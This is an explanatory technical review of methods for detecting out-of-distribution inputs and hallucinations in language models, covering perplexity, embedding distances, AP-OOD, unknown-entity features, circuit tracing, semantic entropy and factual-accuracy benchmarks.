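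Even when perplexity works as a detector, it depends more on the kind of text than on whether the text is new. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) tests this on a model that predicts hidden parts of protein sequences. The researchers collected 1,723 proteins from cellular organisms that entered a public database after the model's release. These new proteins had slightly higher perplexity than older cellular proteins, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between the new proteins and viral proteins.

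Perplexity also measures how predictable the prompt's own tokens are, whereas training support concerns the token that comes next. A prompt that gives a random password and asks the model to repeat it has high perplexity because the password is unpredictable, but any competent model will give the same answer. The sentence about the invented botanist Ilse Varnholt can have much lower perplexity, even though its continuation is unconstrained.

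## Distance from the training data in a model's embeddings

A language model computes a vector for each token at every layer, and averaging the last layer's vectors gives one embedding for the whole text. A new text may be unfamiliar to the model if its embedding is far from those of the training texts. This distance does not depend directly on how predictable the words are, so repetitive text, which often passes a perplexity check, does not automatically pass this one.

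### Scaling each direction by how much it varies

Ordinary distance works badly here because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Take a cloud in two dimensions, centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both 10 units from the centre, but 10 units is one standard deviation horizontally and ten standard deviations vertically. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Most detectors use its square:

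$$D^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of the cloud and Σ is its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. The squared distance is 10²/100 = 1 for the point (10, 0) and 10²/1 = 100 for (0, 10).

Apart from a constant, D² is twice the negative log-density of a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) fitted to the cloud of training embeddings. The detector is therefore another density threshold, applied to embeddings instead of pixels. It also scores the centre of the cloud as the most familiar point, even if no training text lies near it.

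Like the likelihood ratio, the relative version subtracts a background score. It uses a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of text such as web pages:

$$D^2_{\text{rel}}(x)=D^2_{\text{train}}(x)-D^2_{\text{background}}(x)$$

Suppose the background cloud has the same centre as the training cloud but variances of 100 and 25. The point (30, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from both clouds, so its relative score is 0. The point (0, 2.5) has a squared distance of 6.25 from the training cloud and 0.25 from the background cloud, so its relative score is 6. The first point is farther from the training cloud by plain distance, but the second has the higher relative score because it lies in a direction in which web text varies much more than the training texts do. In the first point's direction, both vary equally.

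### A news summarizer and other publishers' articles

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied this method to models that write text. Their models included PEGASUS, a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. When given CNN articles, it sometimes wrote only "All images are copyrighted", including for an article about a man who fled the police by jumping into a creek.

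The team fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC articles and another to 10,000 web pages. They did the same for the summaries, using the vectors the model computes while writing. These are the AUROCs for telling other sources apart from new BBC articles:

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity of the summary | Distance of the article | Relative distance of the article | Relative distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
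| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Perplexity here is measured on the summary the model wrote, not the article. An AUROC of 0.424 means that summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have slightly lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. This may be partly because a stock phrase about copyright is easy to predict once the model has begun it.

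Hofmann and colleagues later repeated the test on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The relative distance of the summaries still had a high AUROC, at 0.934, but the AUROC for their plain distance fell from 0.944 in the original test to 0.627. Ren's team measured distance from summaries written by people, while the later test seems to have used summaries written by the model, which may explain the drop.

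Checking the summaries gave better results for news, but checking the article lets a system reject it before writing a summary, which saves nearly all of the computing time. For a batch of 32 texts, Hofmann and colleagues measured half a millisecond for computing the distance, 28 milliseconds for processing the articles and about 35 seconds for writing the summaries.

The distance can also show which part of a text is strange. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from an article and recomputed the relative score. In an article that contained stray tweets with emojis, removing a tweet lowered the score and removing a sentence of the main text raised it.

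### Legal texts that the translator handled well

The team's other model translated English into French. Relative distance again did much better than perplexity on most test sets, with one exception. This table compares the AUROC for the English sentences with the BLEU score of their translations. BLEU measures translation quality by word overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Translations of new sentences from the model's training domain scored 41.8.

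| Test sentences | BLEU | AUROC, relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | 53.8 | 0.389 |
| News from 2014 | 39.8 | 0.798 |
| Medical texts | 34.2 | 0.840 |
| Computing texts | 28.3 | 0.959 |
| Film and television subtitles | 22.8 | 0.969 |
| The Koran | 12.9 | 0.957 |

For the French output, the AUROC on legal texts was even lower, at 0.355, and perplexity reached only 0.392. Both methods rated the legal texts as more familiar than text from the translator's training domain, which is a bad failure by the usual standard. But the translator also performed best on the legal texts. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in these texts occurred in a sample of the training data, a higher share than for any other test set, including the one from the training domain.

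The low score was probably more accurate than the label "out-of-distribution" if the question is whether the training data determine the translation. By contrast, the detector separated the 2014 news from the translator's own domain with an AUROC of 0.798, even though the translator did about as well on both. A system that rejected distant inputs would have refused many sentences it could translate.

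### Deciding when to abstain

The quality of a summary matters more to a summarizer's user than where the article came from. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well each score predicted the ratings. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. In the table, a positive number means that summaries with lower scores (less perplexity or distance) tended to get higher ratings.

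| Source of the text | Perplexity | Relative distance of the summary | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit stories | 0.081 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.068 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

Perplexity's correlation with quality fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on dialogues, while distance's correlation with quality rose. Each source had only 100 summaries, which gives the correlations in the first four rows a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the opposite trends in the two columns are more convincing than any single figure.

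To combine perplexity with distance, Ren and colleagues converted each into a percentile rank and added the ranks. A summary with higher perplexity than 30% of the others and a greater distance than 80% of them scores 110. The system refuses the texts with the highest sums. When the researchers raised the share of refusals step by step, the system refused the dialogues and Reddit stories first. It kept nearly all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was refusing about 30% of the texts. This order matched the average ratings, which were lowest for the dialogues and highest for the BBC articles.

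Combining the scores gave a modest gain. Averaged over all refusal rates, the quality measure was 0.458 with perplexity, 0.474 with distance and 0.478 with the sum. For translation, the figures were 0.627, 0.623 and 0.647 on a different scale. Distance alone did better than perplexity on translation only when the system refused more than about 65% of the sentences.

Ren and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that perplexity estimates aleatoric uncertainty and distance estimates epistemic uncertainty. This fits a prompt such as "I tossed a fair coin and it landed on", where the prediction is spread out but the text is familiar. However, the two measures don't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A model can also spread its prediction because it lacks data, and the 2014 news was far from the training data but not hard to translate.

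### What averaging the tokens removes

Representing a whole text as a single embedding requires combining its token vectors, and averaging them can discard the information needed to detect unfamiliar text. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. In every familiar text, one token vector lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while in every unfamiliar text they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each token vector in the unfamiliar texts is far from those in the familiar texts, but both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't reliably tell them apart.

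Their method, AP-OOD, published in February 2026, replaces the equal weights with learned ones. It has a set of learned vectors, and each one picks out the tokens that point in its direction. For a learned vector w and a text with token vectors z₁, ..., z_S, the weights and the resulting summary value are

$$a_s=\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot z_s}}{\sum_{r}e^{\beta\,w\cdot z_r}},\qquad v(w)=\sum_s a_s\,(w\cdot z_s)$$

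The number β controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the matching tokens. In the example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The tokens of a familiar text have products of 2 and −2 with w, so they get weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and v is 1.93. The tokens of an unfamiliar text both have a product of 0, so v is 0. With β = 0, the weights would be equal and v would be 0 for both texts.

AP-OOD computes the same value for all the training tokens pooled together, squares the difference between the text's value and this reference value, and adds up the squares over all the learned vectors. With β = 0 and as many learned vectors as the embedding has dimensions, the sum can equal the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Training adjusts the vectors so that familiar texts get small distances. A term in the loss penalizes short vectors, because vectors of length zero would make every distance zero.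 The language model does not change.

On the BBC summarizer, with the threshold set so that 95% of BBC articles pass, plain distance missed 39.7% of the unfamiliar articles on average. The best earlier method missed 27.8%, and AP-OOD missed 4.7%. The largest improvement came on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where plain distance missed 92% and AP-OOD missed 13%. Hofmann and colleagues also ran AP-OOD with β = 0, which turns the attention back into an average. The mean AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.841, so most of the gain comes from the weighting.

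This version of AP-OOD was not trained on unfamiliar text, but some was used to choose β and the number of learned vectors. The chosen settings were those that best separated BBC articles from web pages. Plain distance has no such settings, so the comparison slightly favours AP-OOD.

The toy example also exaggerates how much information averaging removes. Ren and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell the averaged embeddings of BBC articles from those of web pages. The classifier separated BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.997, while plain distance reached 0.651 on the same averages. The averages therefore still contained the difference between the publishers, but plain distance gave too little weight to the directions that distinguish them.

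Translation was harder for every method. AP-OOD missed 70% of the unfamiliar sentences when it used the output, and perplexity missed 77%. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity is more useful in translation than in summarization because a sentence has far fewer correct translations than an article has good summaries. When many outputs are acceptable, high perplexity may only reflect the choice among them.

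How well perplexity works depends heavily on the particular translation model, though. For computing texts, its AUROC was 0.343 in the 2022 study and 0.913 in the 2026 study. Both teams trained the same architecture on the same English–French data, but they used different optimizers and trained for different lengths of time.

### A model trained on the Pile

A summarizer of BBC articles has a narrow idea of what is normal, while a general-purpose language model's training data contain almost every kind of text. Hofmann and colleagues tested this harder case with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, by asking the detectors to separate five other collections from the Pile itself. The model did not write anything in this test, so both perplexity and distance describe the text under examination. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

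| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 65.1 | 35.3 | 88.0 |
| Companies' annual reports | 48.3 | 54.7 | 68.1 |
| Articles about long COVID | 89.5 | 75.5 | 91.8 |
| Hospital records | 85.9 | 75.7 | 86.4 |
| Tweets | 99.2 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Average | 77.6 | 67.8 | 86.7 |

With Pythia, perplexity did better than Mahalanobis distance, the reverse of the result for the summarizer. Part of the reversal may come from a change in what perplexity measured. The summarizer tests used the perplexity of the model's own summary, which can be low even if the article is strange, while the Pythia tests used the perplexity of the strange text itself. The summarizer tests did not include the perplexity of the articles, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from Pythia's broader training data.

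Breadth should matter, though, because a single Gaussian fits a mixture of very different texts poorly. Suppose half the training texts have a coordinate near −10 and the other half near 10, each group with a variance of 1. The combined mean is 0 and the variance is 101. A text at 0 is ten standard deviations from either group, but its squared distance is 0, while a typical training text at 10 scores about 1. The detector would therefore score the strange text as more familiar. Something like this may have happened with the 4chan posts. Their AUROC of 35.3 means that they were usually closer to the centre of the Pile than the Pile's own texts were.

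Perplexity measures a text against the kind of training text it resembles, rather than against a single centre. A language model predicts more code after a few lines of code, and medical prose after the opening of a medical article. A broad training set gives the model more kinds of text to draw on.

The single Gaussian can't fully explain the low scores, because a detector that measures the distance to nearby training texts assumes nothing about how the embeddings are distributed, and its average was even lower, at 65.3. AP-OOD did much better with the same model's token vectors, even though it also uses one reference value per learned vector for the entire Pile. This suggests that averaging the token vectors caused much of the poor performance.

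Relative distance would not be an easy remedy because, like the likelihood ratio, it needs a background broader than the training data.

AP-OOD's lead also shrinks at a practical threshold. When the threshold lets 95% of the Pile texts pass, AP-OOD misses 55.8% of the unfamiliar texts and perplexity misses 59.3%. On 4chan posts, AP-OOD misses 88% and perplexity misses 73%. AP-OOD misses this many despite an AUROC of 88.0 because most of the posts score higher than a typical Pile text but below the top 5%.

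Pythia-160M is also tiny by current standards. Hofmann and colleagues name another obstacle to using the method on larger models, besides secret training data and the shortage of clearly unfamiliar test data. Larger models are trained in several stages, so it is unclear which distribution should count as normal.

### Pretrained models as "near perfect" detectors

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) were much more optimistic in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, calling pretrained language models "near perfect" at detecting text from another domain. They embedded newsgroup posts using RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis distance from these embeddings separated the posts from six other datasets with an AUROC of 1.000, to three decimal places, and from movie reviews with an AUROC of 0.990.

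In this experiment, "in-distribution" means belonging to the chosen dataset, not to the text on which RoBERTa was trained. A movie review may closely resemble RoBERTa's training data and still be easy to distinguish from a newsgroup post. The datasets differ in length and format as well as subject. The near-perfect scores therefore show that RoBERTa's embeddings separate texts by domain, which is useful for a program that should receive only one kind of input, but they don't show that distance can detect text outside the model's pretraining data. The Pile test is closer to that question, and its results were far from perfect.

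The scores also fell sharply when the unfamiliar text came from the same domain as the familiar text. Uppaal and colleagues split a news dataset by category and treated some categories as unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.550, barely better than guessing, and distance to nearby examples had an AUROC of 0.816. Fine-tuning the model to classify the familiar categories raised these figures to 0.877 and 0.925.

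Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on texts from other domains. When the task was to distinguish newsgroup posts from sentence pairs in a test of logical inference, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.945. The pretrained model puts all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, regardless of topic. Fine-tuning splits this cluster into one per topic, and texts from other domains then fall in the gaps between them. The pretrained model therefore works best for detecting texts from other domains, but it can't yet classify the posts, since it assigned them to the correct one of 20 topics only 5% of the time.

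Models that write text gave similar results. *How Good Are Large Language Models at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested the original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the embedding of the last token instead of an average. Mahalanobis distance detected texts from other datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.991 at every model size. In a test on requests to a banking or travel assistant, where the unfamiliar requests came from the same domain as the familiar ones but were of different kinds, the AUROC was about 0.90 for the smallest model and about 0.95 for the largest.

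Larger models did not consistently score higher, since the 30-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 13-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar requests raised its scores to 0.958 for banking and 0.980 for travel, at least as high as those of the largest model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also kept its near-perfect scores on other datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their fine-tuning method, in which the model learns to write the category's name instead of choosing among fixed labels.

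The choice of layer also affects detection. Most of these tests used the last layer or the one before it, but *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) reports that combining all the layers raised AUROC by more than three points for text classifiers.

### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that better distances can't solve the problem, because being far from the training features is not the same as coming from a different distribution. In their example, an image classifier has never learned to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlap and nothing computed from those features can separate them.

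To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues took four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed the features of pictures from ImageNet and from other collections. They then trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, information that an ordinary detector never gets. They tested the oracle on new pictures from the same collections. On the more difficult collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly, and they treat its remaining error as irreducible.

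"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle can only draw a straight boundary. Suppose the familiar features form a tight cluster and the unfamiliar ones form a wide ring around it. No straight boundary separates them well, but distance from the centre does. The oracle's failure is good evidence that the features overlap, but other detectors might still do better.

Their other experiment looked at cases where the features do distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but are mixed with many that don't. The team projected the features onto fewer directions, choosing the number that worked best for each unfamiliar collection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one collection made the detector worse on others, so choosing them required knowing what the unfamiliar inputs would look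 like. Relative distance did not solve this problem. For the two vision transformers, the more modern of the four classifiers, it improved the results little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

Distance computed over all of an embedding's dimensions can hide a large deviation in one direction. The BBC summarizer's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. If these were independent and normally distributed, the squared distances of familiar texts would average 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A text five standard deviations from the mean in one direction, and ordinary in all the others, would add only 25 to its squared distance. A detector that used only that direction would be almost perfect, but one that used the full distance would have an AUROC of about 0.65.

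The two problems carry over to language models to different degrees. The overlap between cats and dogs came from the classifier's narrow task. A language model has to predict every next token, so training encourages it to represent almost anything that affects the wording. This probably explains why RoBERTa and LLaMA separate whole domains so well. Scale and broad training also help image models, but slowly. The largest model Li and colleagues tested, trained on pictures from across the internet, still had an oracle error of more than 5% on a difficult collection.

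Their only experiment with language does not settle the matter, because it tested confidence rather than distance. They used the language model BART, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary pairs, scores based on the model's confidence missed at least 95% of the pairs built from image captions and 83% to 88% of those built from questions about Wikipedia.

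The problem of useless directions also applies to language models, since it does not depend on how the network was trained. The BBC summarizer had this problem, since the linear classifier found a difference between publishers that plain distance had mostly missed. That classifier needed examples of unfamiliar text, and the web pages used for this happened to work well for detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles. They would not help much with a prompt in ordinary prose about a person who does not exist, because detecting it would require a direction that reflects whether the model recognizes the name.

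## What a model's own signals say about names it does not know

Perplexity and embedding distance are poor at flagging a question about the birth year of Ilse Varnholt, an invented botanist, because the wording is ordinary and only the answer is unconstrained by the training data. But a network that has learned facts about thousands of people may also compute whether a name is familiar. Several teams have looked for signs of missing knowledge in a model's activations or in how much its answers vary.

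### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's vector x as the sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j\,d_j$$

Each direction d_j is a feature, and its activation a_j is zero for most tokens.

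The team took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of unknown and known names:

$$s_j=f_j^{\text{unknown}}-f_j^{\text{known}}$$

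A feature's score is the share of unknown names it is active on minus the share of known names, so a feature active on 60% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.55. To find a feature that works for all kinds of names, they computed this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four. They found a known-name feature the same way, but subtracted the unknown share from the known share.

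The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the unknown-name feature was active on the non-existent player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The known-name feature was active on the real song "Yellow Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs from after the models' training cutoff:

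| Share of the songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The unknown-name feature therefore missed between a quarter and a half of the new songs. Some of these may not be real misses, because a new song can share its title with an older one.

The feature might simply respond to improbable tokens, which would make it a version of perplexity. The team found correlations of at most 0.07 between the features' activations and the probability of the token. These low correlations are weaker evidence against that explanation than they seem, because an on/off signal active on only 0.5% of tokens would have a correlation of just −0.07 even if those tokens were a full standard deviation less probable than the rest. The tokens on which the unknown-name features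 were active tended to be somewhat less probable. "Wilson Brown" is better evidence that the feature doesn't just respond to improbable tokens, since both parts of the name are common.

The labels also depend on what the model could recall. The team did not check how often each name occurs in the training corpus, so a name labeled unknown could be common there.

### Switching the features on and off

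To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma 2 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names and added a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations, starting at the last token of the name. The unmodified model declined to answer some of the questions. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline almost all of them, and removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, although it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

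Boosting the unknown-name feature also affected how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt. The boost made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was famous.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, boosting the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. The changes were also large, about twice the length of the activation vector in Gemma 2 2B. Results were uneven for Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model. With no change, the model's answer was that Barnhorst came from Berlin. A moderate boost to the unknown-name feature produced a refusal, but some larger boosts produced answers describing him as a professional soccer player.

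The team found the features in the base model, the version Google had not trained as an assistant. The same features affect refusals in the chat model, so the team suggests that the later training used a signal that already existed.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers a question. They built a more interpretable copy of the model from 30 million features, followed which features activated or suppressed others on a given prompt, and tested their findings by changing those features in the original model.

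One example is Michael Batkin, a name Claude does not recognize. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, Claude wrote "Pickleball". When asked as an assistant which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

In the chat format, the word "sport" activates features that promote naming a sport, while features that are active for any chat prompt activate a competing group that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer". Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" group. Nothing suppresses that group for Batkin, so the model outputs an apology.

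If the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". The model therefore declines to answer by default unless it recognizes the name.

When the researchers activated the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical", but activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also needed strong interventions, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

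The same circuit can make Claude invent an answer. When asked for a paper by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group even though the model could not recall a paper. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

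The circuit seems to respond largely to whether the name is familiar, but the question is about how the name relates to something else. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports a similar case, in which a model given an Arabic prompt confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. A signal for unfamiliar names can flag the name Ilse Varnholt, but it is much less useful for an obscure question about a famous botanist.

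### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach needs no access to the network's internals. It asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ. Counting different strings would not work, because "1887" and "She was born in 1887" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the formula as

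$$SE=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid\text{prompt})\,\log P(C_i\mid\text{prompt})$$

where C_i is the i-th group. Its probability can be estimated as its share of the answers. Here are four made-up cases with ten answers each:

| Question | Answers by group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varnholt's birth year, first model | 1887 (4), 1923 (3), 1901 (2), 1850 (1) | 1.28 |
| Ilse Varnholt's birth year, second model | 1887 (10) | 0 |
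| Charles Darwin's birth year | 1809 (10) | 0 |
| Result of a fair coin toss | heads (5), tails (5) | 0.69 |

A threshold of 0.5 correctly flags the first model's answers. But the second model's invented year gets the same score as Darwin's real one, because entropy measures only how much the answers vary. The threshold also wrongly flags the coin toss, where varied answers are correct.

If a model gives 1887 a probability of 95%, ten sampled answers will all be 1887 about 60% of the time. Sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, makes agreement even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, an 80–20 probability split between two years becomes 94–6. A separately trained model could be just as confident about 1923, and comparing the two models' answers would then reveal that the year was made up.

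Li and colleagues found that individual scores of this kind work well for some models and datasets and badly for others, so they combine several. They first collect prompts that the model answers correctly, and compare each new prompt's scores with those of these calibration prompts. For each score, if m of the n calibration prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, the new prompt gets a p-value of (1 + m)/(1 + n). With 999 calibration prompts, of which nine score at least as high, the p-value is 0.01. The method flags the prompt if its p-values are low enough, with thresholds that limit the false positive rate. Combining scores should help when one score misses variation that another detects. It would not help with the second model in the table, because all the scores they describe compare the sampled answers with each other, and that model's answers are identical.

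### What a larger model would know

A signal that separates missing knowledge from real randomness would avoid the false alarm on the coin toss. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. A small model may be unsure how to continue either one.

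Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so the team used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They chose tokens where the small model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely options. If the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the larger model was about as unsure as the small one, they labelled the small model's uncertainty "aleatoric-like". They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

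For LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia articles from after the training cutoff. The small model's entropy alone reached only 0.54 within that band. The same probe scored 0.82 on code without further training, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia. With smaller Pythia models, the score fell from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

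These results leave out the intermediate cases. When the team included them, using a single cut-off of 1 bit for the larger model's entropy, accuracy for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter pair fell from about 85% to about 75%.

They also tried a test that needs no larger model. It inserts a possible answer before the prompt, as if it came from another document, and measures whether the model copies it. For example, a model that has not learned where Vänern is should readily copy "Sweden" from the inserted text, while a model that has learned that a coin is fair should not put nearly all its probability on "heads" when that is inserted. The test worked moderately well for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, but performed close to chance for Pythia.

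The main weakness of the labels is that they are unreliable for invented people such as Ilse Varnholt. A larger model has no more information about her than a small one. If both spread their predictions over many years, her birth year gets the same "aleatoric-like" label as a coin toss. If the larger model is confident about a wrong year, her birth year is labeled as knowable. The probe learns to predict when a better-informed model would be confident, which is useful for real but obscure facts and much less useful for people who do not exist.

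### OOD scores applied to the answer

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each step of writing as a classification problem with one class per token, and adapt two OOD detectors for image classifiers. One measures how closely the network's final vector z points in the direction of the winning token's output embedding. The other measures how far z would have to move for another token to win. For a winning token a, a competitor c and output embeddings w, and leaving out any bias terms, this distance is

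$$D=\frac{(w_a-w_c)\cdot z}{\lVert w_a-w_c\rVert}$$

Suppose z is (2, 1), and the two tokens' embeddings are (3, 0) and (0, 4). The tokens' scores are 6 and 4, the difference between the embeddings has length 5, and the distance is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. The detector divides this distance by the length of z, then averages over competing tokens and over the whole answer, and a small average suggests a wrong answer.

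These are the AUROCs for recognizing wrong answers to commonsense questions (CSQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra problems (AQuA):

| Model and questions | Perplexity of the answer | Semantic entropy | Distance to other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.647 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.591 | 0.725 |
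| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.668 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

The distance did best in every row, but the comparison disadvantages semantic entropy, which used only three answers per question. Liu and colleagues also warn that their scores' advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long, as birth years are.

The distance score measures the model's confidence and does not compare the prompt with any training data, so a model that confidently invents the same year every time could also pass. The original detectors use the average of the training features, which is impractical to compute for a language model, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a point derived from the output embeddings. For Llama 3.2, that point is zero.

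### From a signal to a refusal

A model can answer a question even when its internal signals carry some information that the answer is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predict mistakes in the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, using only questions that it had answered. One feature, measured before the model began its answer, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The same feature was active in news reports about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

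Asking a model directly whether it knows a name is unreliable. When asked if it was sure it knew a particular name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Claude guessed about Michael Batkin in one format and declined in the other, though the network was the same, which shows how much the response depends on training and format.

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests them on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

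$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions that it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis ranks models by accuracy, the share of all questions that they answer correctly. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

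A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the firm also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrong and guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. A model can therefore know a lot and still guess often. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered only about 59% correctly. Its net score was higher because it declined more often.

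Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, the best net scores were only slightly above zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Both figures predate version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they are not directly comparable with Argon's 4%.

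The hallucination rate measures only what a model does when it lacks the answer. A model that guesses often may have no usable signal of its ignorance, or its training may have rewarded answering even when it had one. Telling these cases apart would require looking at the model's activations, as Ferrando and colleagues did with Gemma, and outsiders cannot do that when the weights are secret.

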